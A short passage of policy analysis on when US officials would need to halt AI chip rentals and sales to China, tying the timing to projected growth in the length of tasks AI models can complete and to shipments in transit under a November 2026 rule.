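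Even a clear signal can come after the chips have shipped. Public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend continues, they will reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, around May 2027. If officials halted chip sales at that point, the loss would begin to affect Chinese models between mid-2028 and mid-2029. Chips already in transit might still arrive. When the November 2026 rule took effect, shipments in transit had until December 21 to arrive, AIAIAI.FYI reports.

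Officials therefore need different signals for rentals and outright sales. Washington can wait for strong evidence before ending rentals, as long as contracts and rules let it act within days. For chips sold outright, it would have to act on evidence that AGI might be two years away, when the signs are weakest and sellers can most easily dispute them.
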